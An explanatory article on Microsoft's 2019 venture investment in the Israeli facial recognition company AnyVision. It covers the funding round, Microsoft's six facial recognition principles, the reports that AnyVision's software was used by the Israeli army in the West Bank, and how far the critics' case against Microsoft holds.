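# Microsoft's 2019 investment in AnyVision and its facial recognition principles

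## The 2019 funding round and the companies in it

Microsoft's venture capital fund, M12, bought a minority stake in the Israeli company AnyVision in June 2019. AnyVision made facial recognition software, which identifies people by turning an image of a face into a set of numbers and comparing them with the numbers for other faces. Six months earlier, Microsoft had published six principles for its own use of the technology, and AnyVision agreed to comply with them as part of the deal. In July 2019, Israeli journalists reported that the army was using AnyVision's software to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft commissioned an audit and agreed in March 2020 to sell its shares.

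### M12 and corporate venture capital

A venture capital fund buys shares in young private companies, hoping to sell the shares later for much more. Most invest money from outsiders, such as pension funds and university endowments. A corporate venture fund invests the money of a single parent company, which may want something besides profit, such as a future customer or an early look at a new technology.

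Microsoft set up its venture fund in 2016 as Microsoft Ventures, a name it had previously used for a network of startup coaching programs. According to Global Venturing's *Microsoft Ventures completes journey to M12*, the overlap confused both the startups and the fund's own staff. So Microsoft renamed the fund M12 in 2018 ("M" for Microsoft, 12 for the number of letters in "entrepreneur"). Jones (2024) reported in *Microsoft gave its venture fund $275 million this year* that Microsoft refills the fund every year from its own balance sheet, and that the fund invested less than $100 million a year in its early days. The fund's head, Nagraj Kashyap, wrote in Microsoft's *Meeting entrepreneurs on their terms* (2019) that by March 2019 it had just over 20 staff and almost 80 companies in its portfolio.

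Microsoft's management seems not to have steered M12 very closely in 2019, which matters for judging the AnyVision deal. Jones describes the fund of those years as a generalist that ran fairly independently and looked for financial returns. Kashyap's successor, Michelle Gonzalez, announced a strategy "tightly aligned to Microsoft" only in January 2023, in Microsoft's *M12 ventures down a new path* (2023). Corporate leaders, not M12, handled Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, also in 2019. Still, M12 invested Microsoft's money, and its statement about AnyVision, *Response from Microsoft* (2019), described it as "the corporate venture arm of Microsoft".

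### AnyVision in 2019

AnyVision's chief executive, Eylon Etshtein, founded the company in 2015 with Shlomo Ben-Artzi and Neil Robertson, a professor who became its chief technology officer, according to Globes' *Facial recognition co AnyVision raises $31m*. Etshtein had earlier co-founded Emka Digital and run its technology. AnyVision's accountant, Yaniv Cohen, told a conference in June 2019 that the company had built its first prototype in 2014 and released a product three years later, and that its customers included government bodies, security agencies and foreign corporations. TheMarker's *This Israeli Face-recognition Startup Is Secretly Tracking Palestinians* reported his remarks and was the first article to connect the company with surveillance inside the West Bank.

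AnyVision's revenue rose sixfold in 2018, and its staff grew from 130 in July 2018 to more than 240 in June 2019. It had offices in Tel Aviv, New York, Mexico, London and Singapore, and a research team in Belfast. The company renamed itself Oosto in November 2021.

AnyVision's leadership had strong connections to Israel's security services. Its president, Amir Kain, had run the Defense Ministry's security department from 2007 to 2015. Tamir Pardo, a former head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sat on its board of advisers. Solon (2019) also reported in the NBC News investigation *Why did Microsoft fund an Israeli firm that surveils West Bank Palestinians?* that several employees had done their military service in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. Such careers are common in Israeli technology companies and don't prove how any particular customer used the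 software, but they gave an investor good reason to ask about military customers. Etshtein told Solon that "Israel was the first territory where we validated our technology", though he said more than 95 percent of revenue came from outside the country by then.

### Verification and live identification

AnyVision sold three products. Shops used Insights to see what customers were looking at in the aisles. The other two, SesaMe and Better Tomorrow, recognized people in two ways that are easy to confuse.

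SesaMe performed verification, comparing one face with one stored record to confirm that a person was who they claimed to be. Bank Hapoalim, an Israeli bank, used it to let people open accounts through its phone app. Applicants knew about the check and took part in it.

AnyVision's main product, Better Tomorrow, identified people live by comparing the faces in a camera feed with a list of people. AnyVision's *Better Tomorrow Dashboard User Guide* (February 2019) uses the example of a building with 10 cameras. After an operator adds someone's photograph to a watchlist, the system raises an alert whenever that person walks past any of the cameras. Solon reported that AnyVision itself called the system "non-voluntary" because nobody has to enroll before the software can identify them.

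The guide describes the process in four stages. The software first divides each video frame into a grid and looks for faces or bodies. It then extracts a mathematical model of each one's features. It repeats this frame after frame to track the person's movement, which also helps with poor angles and low resolution. Last, it compares the model with those on the watchlist and scores each comparison from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical images. A score above a set threshold triggers the alert.

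AnyVision recommended a threshold of 0.375 for comparing one face with one record, and a stricter 0.55 for comparing a face with a whole database. The guide doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that each additional comparison adds another chance of a false match. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. An impostor using someone else's identity card then has a 0.01 percent chance of being accepted. If the software compares an innocent passer-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5 percent. An error rate that is tolerable for a bank login can therefore be a serious problem for a street camera.

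Live identification also affects people who are not on any list. By default, Better Tomorrow kept detections for 30 days, and an operator could search all of them, including those of strangers. When adding a new suspect, the operator could have the system search the stored detections and mark that person's earlier appearances. A timeline then showed where the suspect had been, camera by camera. The guide suggests putting "main suspects" in one group and "their known associates" in another. A "Privacy Mode" stopped the system from saving the faces of people who weren't enrolled, but the customer decided whether to switch it on.

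This is hard to reconcile with the press release for the June 2019 funding, in which AnyVision (2019) wrote that its technology "does not collect or share user data, nor does it capture images". Perhaps the company meant that it never received its customers' recordings. But the statement was wrong about what the software did on a customer's premises, unless the customer had chosen the private setting.

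A product's name does not show which kind of recognition a customer used, because Better Tomorrow could also make one-to-one comparisons. Both kinds are at issue in the West Bank. AnyVision acknowledged supplying verification gates at the crossings where Palestinian workers enter Israel, but it denied reports of a secret project to identify people live through cameras deeper inside the territory.

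The West Bank is under Israeli military control, and the Palestinian Authority, a Palestinian government with limited powers, has jurisdiction over parts of it. The Israeli government restricts the movement of the Palestinians who live there and keeps them under surveillance. These Palestinians, whose faces the cameras would record, are not Israeli citizens and cannot vote in Israeli elections.

### From $28 million to $74 million

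Young companies raise money in rounds, selling new shares to investors at an agreed price each time. The first large round, after the founders' own money and smaller "seed" investments, is usually called the Series A, and later rounds are called Series B, Series C and so on. M12 usually invested between Series A and Series D. AnyVision's Series A stayed open for eleven months and grew in three steps.

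Bosch, the German engineering group, led the first step of the funding, which raised $28 million in July 2018. Bosch makes security cameras, and Bernhard Schuster, a senior manager in that business, explained in Biometric Update's *AnyVision raises $28 million and will collaborate with Bosch* that customers kept asking for recognition software to go with them.

Another $15 million brought the round to $43 million by November. Qualcomm Ventures, the investment arm of the mobile chipmaker Qualcomm, announced that month that its contribution was the first investment from a new $100 million artificial intelligence fund. The venture firm Lightspeed had apparently joined at the same time, but AnyVision did not name it until January 2019, according to Biometric Update's *AnyVision reveals Series A investment details and announces two new offices*. The holding company Eldridge Industries also invested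 before M12 did.

The last $31 million came from M12, the Silicon Valley firm DFJ Growth and O.G. Tech, which belongs to the Israeli investor Eyal Ofer. AnyVision had secured this money and prepared a press release about a month earlier, but it delayed the announcement while it brought its policies into line with Microsoft's ethical standards, as The Star's *Surveillance startup wins Microsoft backing as a ‘tool for good’* (2019) reported. AnyVision announced the investment on 18 June 2019 and put the whole round at $74 million. TheMarker gave an estimated value for the company of $500 million.

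AnyVision raised $74 million from all investors over the three steps, according to the company, and this total matches the $43 million and $31 million that Globes reported separately. More than half of the money arrived before M12 invested. Windows Central's *Microsoft hires former US Attorney General to audit AnyVision* wrongly attributes the whole sum to Microsoft. Forbes, in its coverage of the controversy, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a group that tracks companies' conduct, mistakenly gave the total as $78 million. Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial recognition deployment controversy pulls in Microsoft* notes the mismatch between $74 million and $78 million but could not explain it. The Israeli business paper Calcalist reported $73 million.

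### What each side stood to gain

AnyVision planned to spend the money on expanding in the countries and industries where it already sold. Etshtein put more emphasis on who the investors were. In the press release he pointed out that AnyVision now had the backing of a chip maker (Qualcomm), a camera maker (Bosch) and a cloud provider (Microsoft), which together covered most of the equipment that a large recognition system runs on. He called this "industrial validation". He soon used Microsoft's backing to defend the company as well. When TheMarker asked him about the controversy over facial recognition, he answered that AnyVision was very sensitive to bias and privacy, and so "Microsoft decided to go with us".

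AnyVision's leading position in a fast-growing market attracted DFJ Growth. Sam Fort, a partner at DFJ Growth, also praised the company's "leadership in driving privacy and ethics standards".

The release quotes nobody from Microsoft or M12, so Microsoft's reasons for investing are partly guesswork. The obvious one is a financial return, given how M12 worked at the time. Microsoft may also have wanted more business for its cloud, since customers could run Better Tomorrow there or on their own machines, and Biometric Update mentions a planned partnership between the two companies. None of this suggests that Microsoft needed AnyVision's software for its own products.

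### How much M12 owned, and what that allowed it to do

M12's share of the money does not appear to be public. AnyVision did not break down the $31 million among the three new investors, and neither the Israeli business press nor M12's later statements give the figure. Qualcomm did not disclose its share either. M12 paid less than the full $31 million, which would have bought about 6 percent of the company at its estimated valuation of $500 million. If that estimate was roughly right and M12 bought shares only in this round, its stake was less than 6 percent.

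A shareholder with most of the votes can choose the board and, through it, replace the chief executive or drop a line of business. An owner of 6 percent can do none of this alone. It can vote its shares, or sell them if it finds a buyer. It has to negotiate any further rights, such as a board seat, a veto over certain decisions or access to the company's contracts, before it invests, while the company still wants something from it. Microsoft made much the same point when it sold its stake, explaining in M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) that minority investments "do not generally allow for the level of oversight or control" that it has over its own technology.

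Three months before the AnyVision announcement, Kashyap promised in the Microsoft post that M12 would never require "rights-of-first", terms that typically give an investor the first chance to buy a startup when it comes up for sale. He thought such terms scared off other bidders and cost founders money. He did not address the conduct of startups' customers, so M12 remained free to set ethical conditions. It did so with AnyVision, and Microsoft secured a right to audit the company's compliance.

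## What Microsoft's principles promised and how they were attached to the deal

The standards AnyVision accepted grew out of Microsoft's campaign for new laws. In July 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for governments to regulate facial recognition and said the company would write its own principles. On 6 December 2018 he presented proposals for the laws and the principles in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and in a blog post, *Facial recognition*.

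### Smith's case for a law

Smith described three problems. Some facial recognition systems made more mistakes with women and people of color, which could lead to biased or even illegal decisions. The technology also threatened privacy, since a shopping mall could recognize its visitors, record what they looked at and bought, and share that history with every store. And a government with enough cameras and computing power could follow "anyone anywhere, or for that matter, everyone everywhere".

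Smith doubted that companies would fix these problems by themselves, because a less careful rival could take a harmful contract that another company had turned down. He warned of a "race to the bottom" in which companies had to choose between acting responsibly and winning business, and he wanted a law that held all of them to the same minimum standard.

The law Smith proposed might also have helped Microsoft commercially, because it would have made every vendor open its software to independent testing, and Microsoft's algorithms had just come out at or near the top of a US government accuracy test. According to the Brookings Institution's transcript, *Facial Recognition* (2018), Smith told his audience that Microsoft believed in regulation "not because we're behind, but because we are ahead".

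Besides testing, Smith wanted vendors to explain the limits of their software in plain terms. He also wanted trained people to review its results before anyone used them to make an important decision. Businesses would have to post a conspicuous notice, and customers who walked in past it would count as having consented.

Smith's strictest rule would let the police use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance of a specified person in public only with a court order, or in an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury. He thought judges should mostly apply the usual standard for a search warrant, which is probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime. Smith argued that faces deserve the same protection as phones. He based the idea on *Carpenter v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court had ruled that June that the police need a warrant to get phone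 records showing where a person has been.

Public Knowledge, a US consumer advocacy group, found "a lot to like" in the proposals, chiefly because Microsoft admitted that self-regulation was not enough. The ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group, objected in *The best way to prevent a surveillance state* (2018) that people cannot meaningfully refuse consent if the only grocery store in their neighborhood uses the technology. It also expected the police to abuse the emergency exception, saying they had abused similar ones after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It wanted Microsoft to stop selling facial recognition to governments.

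The ACLU's most important objection was that Smith's rule covered only the tracking of particular individuals and did not restrict general surveillance. This matters for a product like AnyVision's Better Tomorrow, which compares every passer-by with a watchlist. Smith's law would arguably have required a court order for each person the police wanted to follow, but it would not clearly have stopped them from scanning everyone else to find that person.

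### The six principles

Smith said that companies should not wait for governments to act, and he announced six principles that Microsoft would follow in the meantime:

| Principle | What Microsoft said it would do |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Work to develop and deploy facial recognition in a way that "strives to treat all people fairly" |
| Transparency | Document and explain what the technology can and cannot do |
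| Accountability | Encourage and help customers to keep people in control of uses with serious consequences |
| Non-discrimination | Prohibit unlawful discrimination in its terms of service |
| Notice and consent | Encourage private-sector customers to tell people about the technology and get their consent |
| Lawful surveillance | Argue for safeguards in police surveillance, and not deploy the technology where it believes democratic freedoms would be at risk |

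The principles vary widely in how strongly they are worded. The fairness principle is the weakest, because Microsoft promised only to work toward something that "strives" to be fair, and a biased system could meet that description as long as its makers were trying to improve it.

Under the accountability principle, Microsoft would "encourage and help" its customers, so it would keep its word even if a customer ignored the advice. The same is true of the notice and consent principle. That principle covers only private-sector customers, so Microsoft did not even promise to encourage a police force or an army to tell people it was scanning their faces.

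Transparency is easier to check because anyone can see whether the documents exist. Microsoft published a technical note for customers of Face API, its own facial recognition service. The note explains, for example, that Microsoft stores the numerical models of people's faces under random identifiers, which the customer can then link to names or account numbers.

The non-discrimination principle is firmer still, because it puts a ban in the terms of service, which are part of a contract, so Microsoft could act against a customer who broke it. But the ban covers only discrimination that is already unlawful, and the principle does not specify under which country's law. The sixth principle, lawful surveillance, is the only one in which Microsoft promised to turn away customers who might be obeying every law that applied to them.

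Microsoft repeated the six principles in a second post on 17 December, which linked to a longer explanation of each, and said it aimed to put them into operation by the end of March 2019. Smith said in a January 2019 interview that Microsoft was drafting policies, building testing tools and setting controls on its sales and consulting teams worldwide so that they would not sell the technology for unwanted purposes (Drozdiak, *Microsoft seeks to restrict abuse of its AI-based facial recognition tech*, 2019). AnyVision announced M12's investment almost three months after the March deadline, so these controls should have been working by then. It is unclear whether any of them applied to a venture fund, which neither sold software nor advised customers.

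### What the sixth principle covers

In the sixth principle, Microsoft promised to "advocate for safeguards" for democratic freedoms in "law enforcement surveillance scenarios", which commits it only to arguing for such safeguards. It also promised not to deploy facial recognition "in scenarios that we believe will put these freedoms at risk".

"Law enforcement" normally means the police, so the principle may not cover an army. But the phrase appears only in the first half of the principle, so the promise not to deploy could be broader. A member of the Brookings audience asked Smith whether the six principles applied to military uses. Smith did not answer yes or no. He replied that "these kinds of principles deserve some very serious attention", talked about the danger of misidentifying people from aircraft and drones, and said that Microsoft would supply artificial intelligence to the US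 military while pressing for appropriate laws.

A few minutes later, answering a question about China, he described the principle more broadly, as a global one about where Microsoft was comfortable having its technology "deployed by the state, by governments", which would include an army. Microsoft removed most of the remaining doubt in October 2019, when a spokesman told Solon that the alleged mass surveillance in the West Bank, a military project, "would violate our facial recognition principles".

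Smith's post also gives some idea of what he meant by "democratic freedoms". Democracy, he wrote, depends on people being able to meet, to discuss their views in public and in private, and to move around without constant government surveillance. He evidently thought that people who do not live under a democratic government also have such freedoms to lose, because he later gave freedom of assembly as his reason for refusing a sale in a country that was not free. The threshold is also fairly low, since a use need only put these freedoms "at risk" and nobody has to prove that it has already harmed anyone.

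Microsoft used "deploy" loosely, applying it to itself in the fairness principle and to its customers in the accountability principle. If only the customer who connects the cameras deploys the software, the sixth principle forbids very little, because a company that sells software to the police rarely operates the cameras itself. Smith's decisions about particular customers show that he treated a sale as a deployment too.

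The words "that we believe" let Microsoft decide whether a project endangers people's freedom. Even if outsiders argue that it does, Microsoft breaks its promise only if it agrees with them and goes ahead anyway. On a literal reading, Microsoft could not break the promise if it never asked what its customers were doing, because it would form no belief about the danger. The principle therefore means little unless Microsoft investigates before it acts.

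### The sales Microsoft refused

Microsoft investigated some prospective customers. Smith said at Brookings that the company had already turned down deals, and in January 2019 he described two of them to Drozdiak. One would have amounted to public surveillance in a national capital, in a country where Microsoft was "not comfortable that human rights would be protected". In the other, a US law enforcement agency wanted the technology, but Microsoft saw "an undue risk of discrimination".

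Smith told a Stanford University conference in April that a California agency had wanted facial recognition in its officers' cars and body cameras, to check the face of anyone they pulled over against a database of suspects (Claims Journal, 2019). Microsoft refused because the software, trained mostly on pictures of white people and men, would have made more mistakes with everyone else. Officers would then have held innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often.

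The foreign project would have added facial recognition to cameras covering a country's capital. Freedom House, a US nonprofit that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, had classed the country as not free. Smith said the project would have suppressed freedom of assembly there. His January and April descriptions are so similar that he was probably talking about the same two refusals.

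Microsoft did agree to supply an American prison, reasoning that the cameras would operate in a limited space and make the prison safer. Prisoners can hardly refuse to take part, so Microsoft clearly did not treat consent as essential, and it did not object to government customers as such. It seems to have considered where the cameras would be, whom they would record and what the authorities were likely to do with the results. In an interview after the California refusal, Smith said Microsoft would not sell facial recognition "for the purposes of mass surveillance anywhere in the world", according to IDTechWire.

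Outsiders cannot check these accounts because Microsoft declined to name the customers it had turned down, but the accounts are still the best evidence of how the company understood its promise in the months before M12 invested in AnyVision. Soon after the deal, TheMarker pointed out that Freedom House also rated the West Bank "not free", with 25 points out of 100.

### Whether investing counts as deploying

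When Microsoft sells facial recognition, it deals with the customer directly and can refuse the sale. M12 instead bought shares in AnyVision, which wrote its own software and chose its own customers.

The wording of the principles suggests that they did not cover an investment like this one. Microsoft introduced them as a guide to "how we develop and deploy" the technology, and M12 described them in August 2019 as governing "our facial recognition work", but AnyVision's software was not Microsoft's work. A small shareholder also cannot turn away a particular customer, as a seller can. If the principles had applied to investments automatically, Microsoft would have had less need to ask AnyVision for a separate commitment.

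But Smith wanted a law because he feared that less scrupulous companies would take the contracts Microsoft refused. If Microsoft owns part of such a company, it shares in the profits from those contracts, and its money helps the company win more. AnyVision planned to spend its new funding on expansion. Smith had also said at Brookings that Microsoft wanted to work on the principles "much more broadly, certainly across our industry", and choosing which startups to finance is one of the few direct ways it could do so.

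Amos Toh, an artificial intelligence researcher at Human Rights Watch, told Forbes that it was "incumbent on Microsoft" to consider the human rights risk of investing in a company that supplied an occupying power, according to AURDIP's *Human Rights Groups Slam Microsoft for Investing in Israeli Face-recognition Company*.

M12 did not break the sixth principle just by investing, because buying a minority stake is not deployment in any ordinary sense. But without conditions, the investment would have let Microsoft profit from uses that Microsoft itself had promised not to supply. Microsoft seems to have recognized this, because it asked AnyVision to accept the principles as well.

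### The pledge and the audit rights

M12 wrote in August 2019 that AnyVision had agreed to comply with Microsoft's principles "as part of M12's investment". But their wording was hard to apply to another company, because Microsoft had promised not to deploy the technology where "we believe" that freedoms would be at risk. If "we" now meant AnyVision, AnyVision could decide for itself which uses were dangerous. If it still meant Microsoft, Microsoft needed to know who AnyVision's customers were and what they were doing.

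Microsoft and AnyVision judged customers differently. AnyVision's chief executive, Eylon Etshtein, told TheMarker that it sold only to "democratic countries with proper governments". This test of the buyer ignores who appears on the cameras. Israel could pass it even when the army used the software on Palestinians, who have no vote in Israeli elections. When TheMarker raised this point, Etshtein called it "a huge dilemma" and said he was not the person to ask.

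A written pledge may have settled who would decide. Microsoft and AnyVision called it the "Microsoft Global Finance Portfolio Company Pledge on Facial Recognition" in their joint statement of March 2020, which M12 published. The title suggests a standard form for companies in which Microsoft held shares, rather than a contract written for AnyVision. The text of the pledge does not appear to be public. It may have repeated the six principles word for word or replaced them with something narrower, such as a ban on mass surveillance.

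It is also uncertain when AnyVision signed. Weiss (2020) reports in *Microsoft Divests from AnyVision After Audit into Alleged Mass Surveillance Program* that Microsoft asked AnyVision to sign before the deal was final, but gives no source. M12 and Microsoft referred to the principles in their press statements between August and October 2019 but did not mention a pledge.

Microsoft also told Solon that it had secured audit rights. M12's head, Kashyap, had written in the Microsoft post of March 2019 that the fund had "stopped asking for any special rights", but he mainly meant rights-of-first, such as the right of first refusal.

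Audit rights let Microsoft check AnyVision's compliance rather than rely on its word, but an audit could find a forbidden project only after AnyVision had supplied the software. Unlike a veto, these rights did not let Microsoft block a contract before AnyVision signed it. In October 2019, Microsoft said it would "end our relationship" if it found a violation.

### What Microsoft settled before it invested

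Microsoft's leverage depended on whether M12 had already committed its money when AnyVision delayed the June announcement to work on its policies. The Bloomberg article carried by The Star described the funding as "secured" by then, but also called Microsoft an "incoming investor". TheMarker, summarizing the same article, wrote that the investment itself had been delayed.

Both versions could be right, because investors often agree on terms some time before they sign the final contract or transfer the money. The policy work was a real condition of the deal if M12 had not yet signed, since Microsoft could still have walked away. If M12 was already bound, Microsoft could no longer insist on the promises it was asking for. The word "incoming" and Weiss's account of the pledge both suggest that the deal was still open, but neither is strong evidence.

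The timing of the audit rights is even less certain. In September 2019, three months after the announcement and two months after the first report of surveillance inside the West Bank, an M12 spokesperson told *Fast Company* that AnyVision's commitment was "backed-up by verification mechanisms which we are discussing with them", as quoted in Biometric Update's *AnyVision reevaluates biometrics business in Hong Kong, defends Israeli army work*. The public statements are consistent with two explanations. The June contract may have contained a general right to an audit, with the companies still working out the details, or M12 may have invested first and negotiated the means of checking later, once journalists had begun to ask about it.

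Microsoft did not explain what it had examined before M12 invested, and it declined to tell Solon how it defined the principles or had verified that AnyVision complied with them. Biometric Update wrote that AnyVision's investors, including Microsoft, had concluded that the product met ethical standards for artificial intelligence, but did not describe how they had reached that view.

AnyVision told Solon that it had reviewed all its customers and how they used its software, and had found nothing that violated Microsoft's standards. It gave no details, and a company has a motive to approve of its own customers. Any serious review would have come across the Israeli army, which had announced in February 2019 that it had set up 27 biometric crossings. AnyVision later acknowledged supplying the checkpoint system at 27 crossings and publicly defended it, so it presumably thought the system complied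 with the principles.

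## The West Bank reports and the case against the investment

TheMarker's report came out in mid-July 2019, within four weeks of AnyVision announcing Microsoft's investment. It described two projects for the Israeli army. One was the checkpoint system, which quickly shows soldiers whether a Palestinian crossing into Israel has a work permit. In the other, which TheMarker called "much more confidential", the army used AnyVision's software with cameras deep inside the West Bank to spot and monitor potential attackers.

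TheMarker had better evidence for the checkpoint system than for the camera project. It quoted the army's announcement of the biometric crossings, although the quoted passage did not name a supplier. For the camera project, it wrote only that it "has learned" of AnyVision's involvement, and did not describe a source or document or say where the cameras were.

Two weeks later the Associated Press published a report from Qalandiya, a large crossing between Ramallah and Jerusalem. COGAT, the military body that handles civilian affairs in the West Bank, confirmed that it used facial recognition at the crossing. It would not say whether it used the data anywhere else, according to the version Israel Hayom carried, *Israel invests in high-tech upgrades at West Bank crossings*. The army declined to comment and AnyVision did not respond.

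### Forbes and AnyVision's first answers

In August, Forbes shifted the story's focus to Microsoft when it asked human rights groups about the investment. Shankar Narayan, who directed technology work at the ACLU of Washington, said he had met with Microsoft about facial recognition and found the company open to limits. But the deal did not surprise him, because he saw "a demonstrable gap between action and rhetoric" at Microsoft in particular. He also wondered how closely AETHER, Microsoft's AI ethics advisory board, had examined the deal, according to the Haaretz account that AURDIP republished.

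Forbes also reported that AnyVision sold Better Tomorrow in Russia and Hong Kong. A month earlier Etshtein had told TheMarker that AnyVision sold only to democracies and did not operate in China or sell in Africa or Russia. AnyVision later acknowledged a 2018 trial at a Moscow airport, so it had not always limited itself to democracies. It said it had ended the trial. It denied having any customers or staff in Hong Kong, but it had been advertising for a sales manager there. A Nigerian security company told Solon that it had sold the software to local businesses, and AnyVision denied this too.

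AnyVision's statement to Forbes did not mention the West Bank. According to Biometric Update, the company wrote that it worked with "both civilian and non-civilian entities" and had a responsibility to prevent misuse. Later in August it published a defense of facial recognition at "border crossings", comparing it with the identity checks at some airports. A spokesman confirmed that "border crossings" meant the West Bank crossings, according to NPR's *Face Recognition Lets Palestinians Cross Israeli Checkposts Fast, But Raises Concerns*. Neither AnyVision nor Israeli defense officials would confirm the camera project to NPR.

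### The NBC investigation

NBC News published much more evidence in October. Five sources "familiar with the matter" told Solon that AnyVision's software powered a secret military surveillance project throughout the West Bank. One of them said the project was nicknamed "Google Ayosh". "Ayosh" refers to the occupied territories, and "Google" to the ability to search for people. The company Google was not involved.

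Solon also reported that the project had won AnyVision the Israel Defense Prize in 2018. The official announcement left out the company's name because the work was classified, and AnyVision told its employees not to discuss the award in public. But NBC had seen a photograph of the team accepting a framed certificate praising AnyVision's "direct contribution to the prevention of terror attacks". At the ceremony, the defense minister credited the unnamed winner with preventing "hundreds" of attacks using "large amounts of data".

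The certificate is the hardest evidence to explain away. According to NPR, the checkpoint gates only began to appear in late 2018, so they could hardly have prevented hundreds of attacks in time for a prize that year. AnyVision must have done something else of value for Israeli security. However, the words NBC quoted from the certificate mention neither cameras nor the West Bank, and AnyVision could have earned the prize by, for example, searching recorded footage. Only the anonymous sources link the prize to live identification.

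Solon did not explain what job each of those sources had held or whether they had seen the system working, so it is hard to judge how much they knew. She also interviewed several former employees, who may have been among the five. They had inside knowledge, but they had left AnyVision partly over ethical concerns and partly over bonuses they said it had promised and not paid.

NBC's other main piece of evidence was an AnyVision demonstration video that appeared to show live camera feeds of people, including children, walking through Jerusalem. Haaretz's *Israeli Face-recognition Startup Used in East Jerusalem, NBC Investigation Finds* placed the scene near the Old City's Damascus Gate. Solon reported that Israeli police had used the software to track suspects in East Jerusalem. AnyVision replied that the video did not reflect an "ongoing customer relationship", which does not rule out a past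 one. The police told Haaretz that they had no facial recognition system in East Jerusalem.

The video is weak evidence for the camera project. Israel applies its own civilian law in East Jerusalem and military law in the rest of the West Bank. Haaretz pointed out that only the police or the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, may run such a system on Israeli citizens inside Israel, and that the army may not. A police trial in Jerusalem would therefore have been a separate project with a different customer.

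### AnyVision's changing replies to NBC

When Solon first approached AnyVision, Etshtein denied knowing about "Google Ayosh" and threatened to sue. He called AnyVision the "most ethical company known to man", disputed that the West Bank was occupied and suggested that a Palestinian activist group was paying Solon.

AnyVision then apologized for the outburst and took a neutral position instead. Etshtein wrote that, as a private company, it could not "speak on behalf of any country, company or institution". Days later AnyVision changed its answer again, "affirmatively denying" that it was involved in any project beyond the checkpoints.

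AnyVision's last answer is a clear denial, but the way the company arrived at it makes it less convincing. A supplier to a classified project probably could not have admitted its role, so one would expect a denial whether or not the project existed. AnyVision also never explained what the Defense Prize was for if the checkpoint system was its only work in the West Bank.

### The argument against Microsoft

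The critics' case depends on four claims:

- Microsoft's principles bound AnyVision.
- The army used AnyVision's software for surveillance inside the West Bank.
- That surveillance endangered democratic freedoms.
- Microsoft knew about it or should have found out.

Os Keyes, who researched the ethics of facial recognition at the University of Washington, thought Microsoft wanted to "have their cake and eat it" by treating its principles as abstractions with no bearing on real politics. That criticism is fair only if the four claims are true.

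Both companies said that AnyVision had agreed to comply with the principles. AnyVision evidently thought this commitment covered existing systems, because it told Solon it had checked "all of our installations" against Microsoft's principles. That weakens the best objection, which is that the prize dates from 2018, before the investment, and a promise not to "deploy" the technology in dangerous settings could apply only to new installations.

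The claim that the army used AnyVision's software is the most doubtful part of the case, since the army had other possible suppliers. TSG IT Advanced Systems, a security company in Tel Aviv, had built the Defense Ministry a system that searched footage from West Bank roads for particular cars. NPR reported that the company's chief executive told an Israeli defense website that "we added a facial recognition capability". Sources who knew that facial recognition cameras existed could have been wrong about whose software ran on them.

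Omer Laviv, whose company marketed AnyVision's products to police forces, told NPR that finding a suspect by scanning crowds in real time was still a few decades away. But AnyVision had already told a court in 2017 that its software could identify known offenders among football fans "in real time", according to Haaretz. The case was a lawsuit over a camera contract for a Jerusalem stadium.

Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial biometrics not powering mass surveillance in West Bank* reports that Microsoft's audit later found that AnyVision's technology did not power a mass surveillance program there. Later evidence shows that the army wanted facial recognition beyond the crossings into Israel. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid Final Press Release* (2023) describes Red Wolf, a military system that scans Palestinians' faces without their consent at checkpoints in Hebron, a city inside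 the West Bank. But Red Wolf is a different system, and its existence doesn't show who supplied the cameras in 2019. NBC's sources and the unexplained prize justified an investigation in October 2019, but they did not prove that AnyVision's technology powered a mass surveillance program.

Microsoft largely conceded that the alleged mass surveillance would endanger democratic freedoms when its spokesman said that it would violate the company's facial recognition principles. Microsoft's record also supports the critics, because the company had refused a sale in the capital of a country that Freedom House rated not free, to protect freedom of assembly there.

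The West Bank was not free by the same measure. Freedom House's *West Bank*, which covers 2018, gave the territory 25 points out of 100, and 1 out of 4 for freedom of assembly. An Israeli military order there requires a permit for any political demonstration of more than ten people. If the army could identify everyone in a crowd, it could more easily punish people for joining a demonstration that had no permit.

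Etshtein defended himself by saying that he sold to democracies. Freedom House's *Israel* rates the country free, with 78 points, but that score explicitly excludes the West Bank. A better defense is that Israel was not responsible for all of the West Bank's low score. Freedom House also marked the territory down for the conduct of the Palestinian Authority, which had not held a presidential election since 2005 and spied on its critics. Selling to the Israeli army was therefore not quite like selling to the unnamed government that Microsoft turned away. But the distinction makes little difference to the people being filmed, because they could not vote out the government whose army was watching them.

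The other serious defense is security. Palestinians killed seven Israeli civilians and five members of the security forces in the West Bank during 2018, according to figures Freedom House cited from the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem. If the cameras helped stop such attacks, they saved lives. Smith also accepted some tracking, since his proposed law allowed the police to follow a named suspect with a court order.

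The strength of this defense depends on how many people the army was looking for. Yael Berda, a Harvard researcher, estimated in 2007, from conversations with former Israeli officials, that Israel had a list of about 200,000 potential terrorists in the West Bank, or about a fifth of the male population. Israel could put people on it for living in a village where Hamas, the Islamist movement that controls Gaza, was popular. It isn't known whether the army loaded any such list into a camera system. If it did, mistakes would have been frequent even with very good software. Software that wrongly matched two different faces only once in ten million comparisons would still match about 2 percent of innocent passers-by with someone on a list of 200,000. If 8,000 innocent people walked past a camera in a day, it would raise about 160 false alarms.

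Narayan found it hard to see how using the technology on "a captive population" could comply with Microsoft's principles. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch said the risk went beyond privacy because it affected a group that "has suffered repression and persecution for a long time".

There is no public evidence that Microsoft knew of the camera project when M12 invested. TheMarker was the first to link AnyVision to either project, and the work behind the Defense Prize was classified.

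Even so, there were public signs that AnyVision had security customers. In 2018, RegTech Analyst's *AnyVision secures $28m in Series A from German technology group Bosch* listed police and homeland security among the users of AnyVision's software and mentioned "tactical surveillance". AnyVision had told the court in the stadium case that its systems were running in "Israel's most critical sites". The army had announced its biometric crossings four months before the deal. Microsoft also had time to ask questions, because Globes' *Israeli facial recognition co AnyVision raises $28m* (2018) had named Microsoft among AnyVision's customers and partners.

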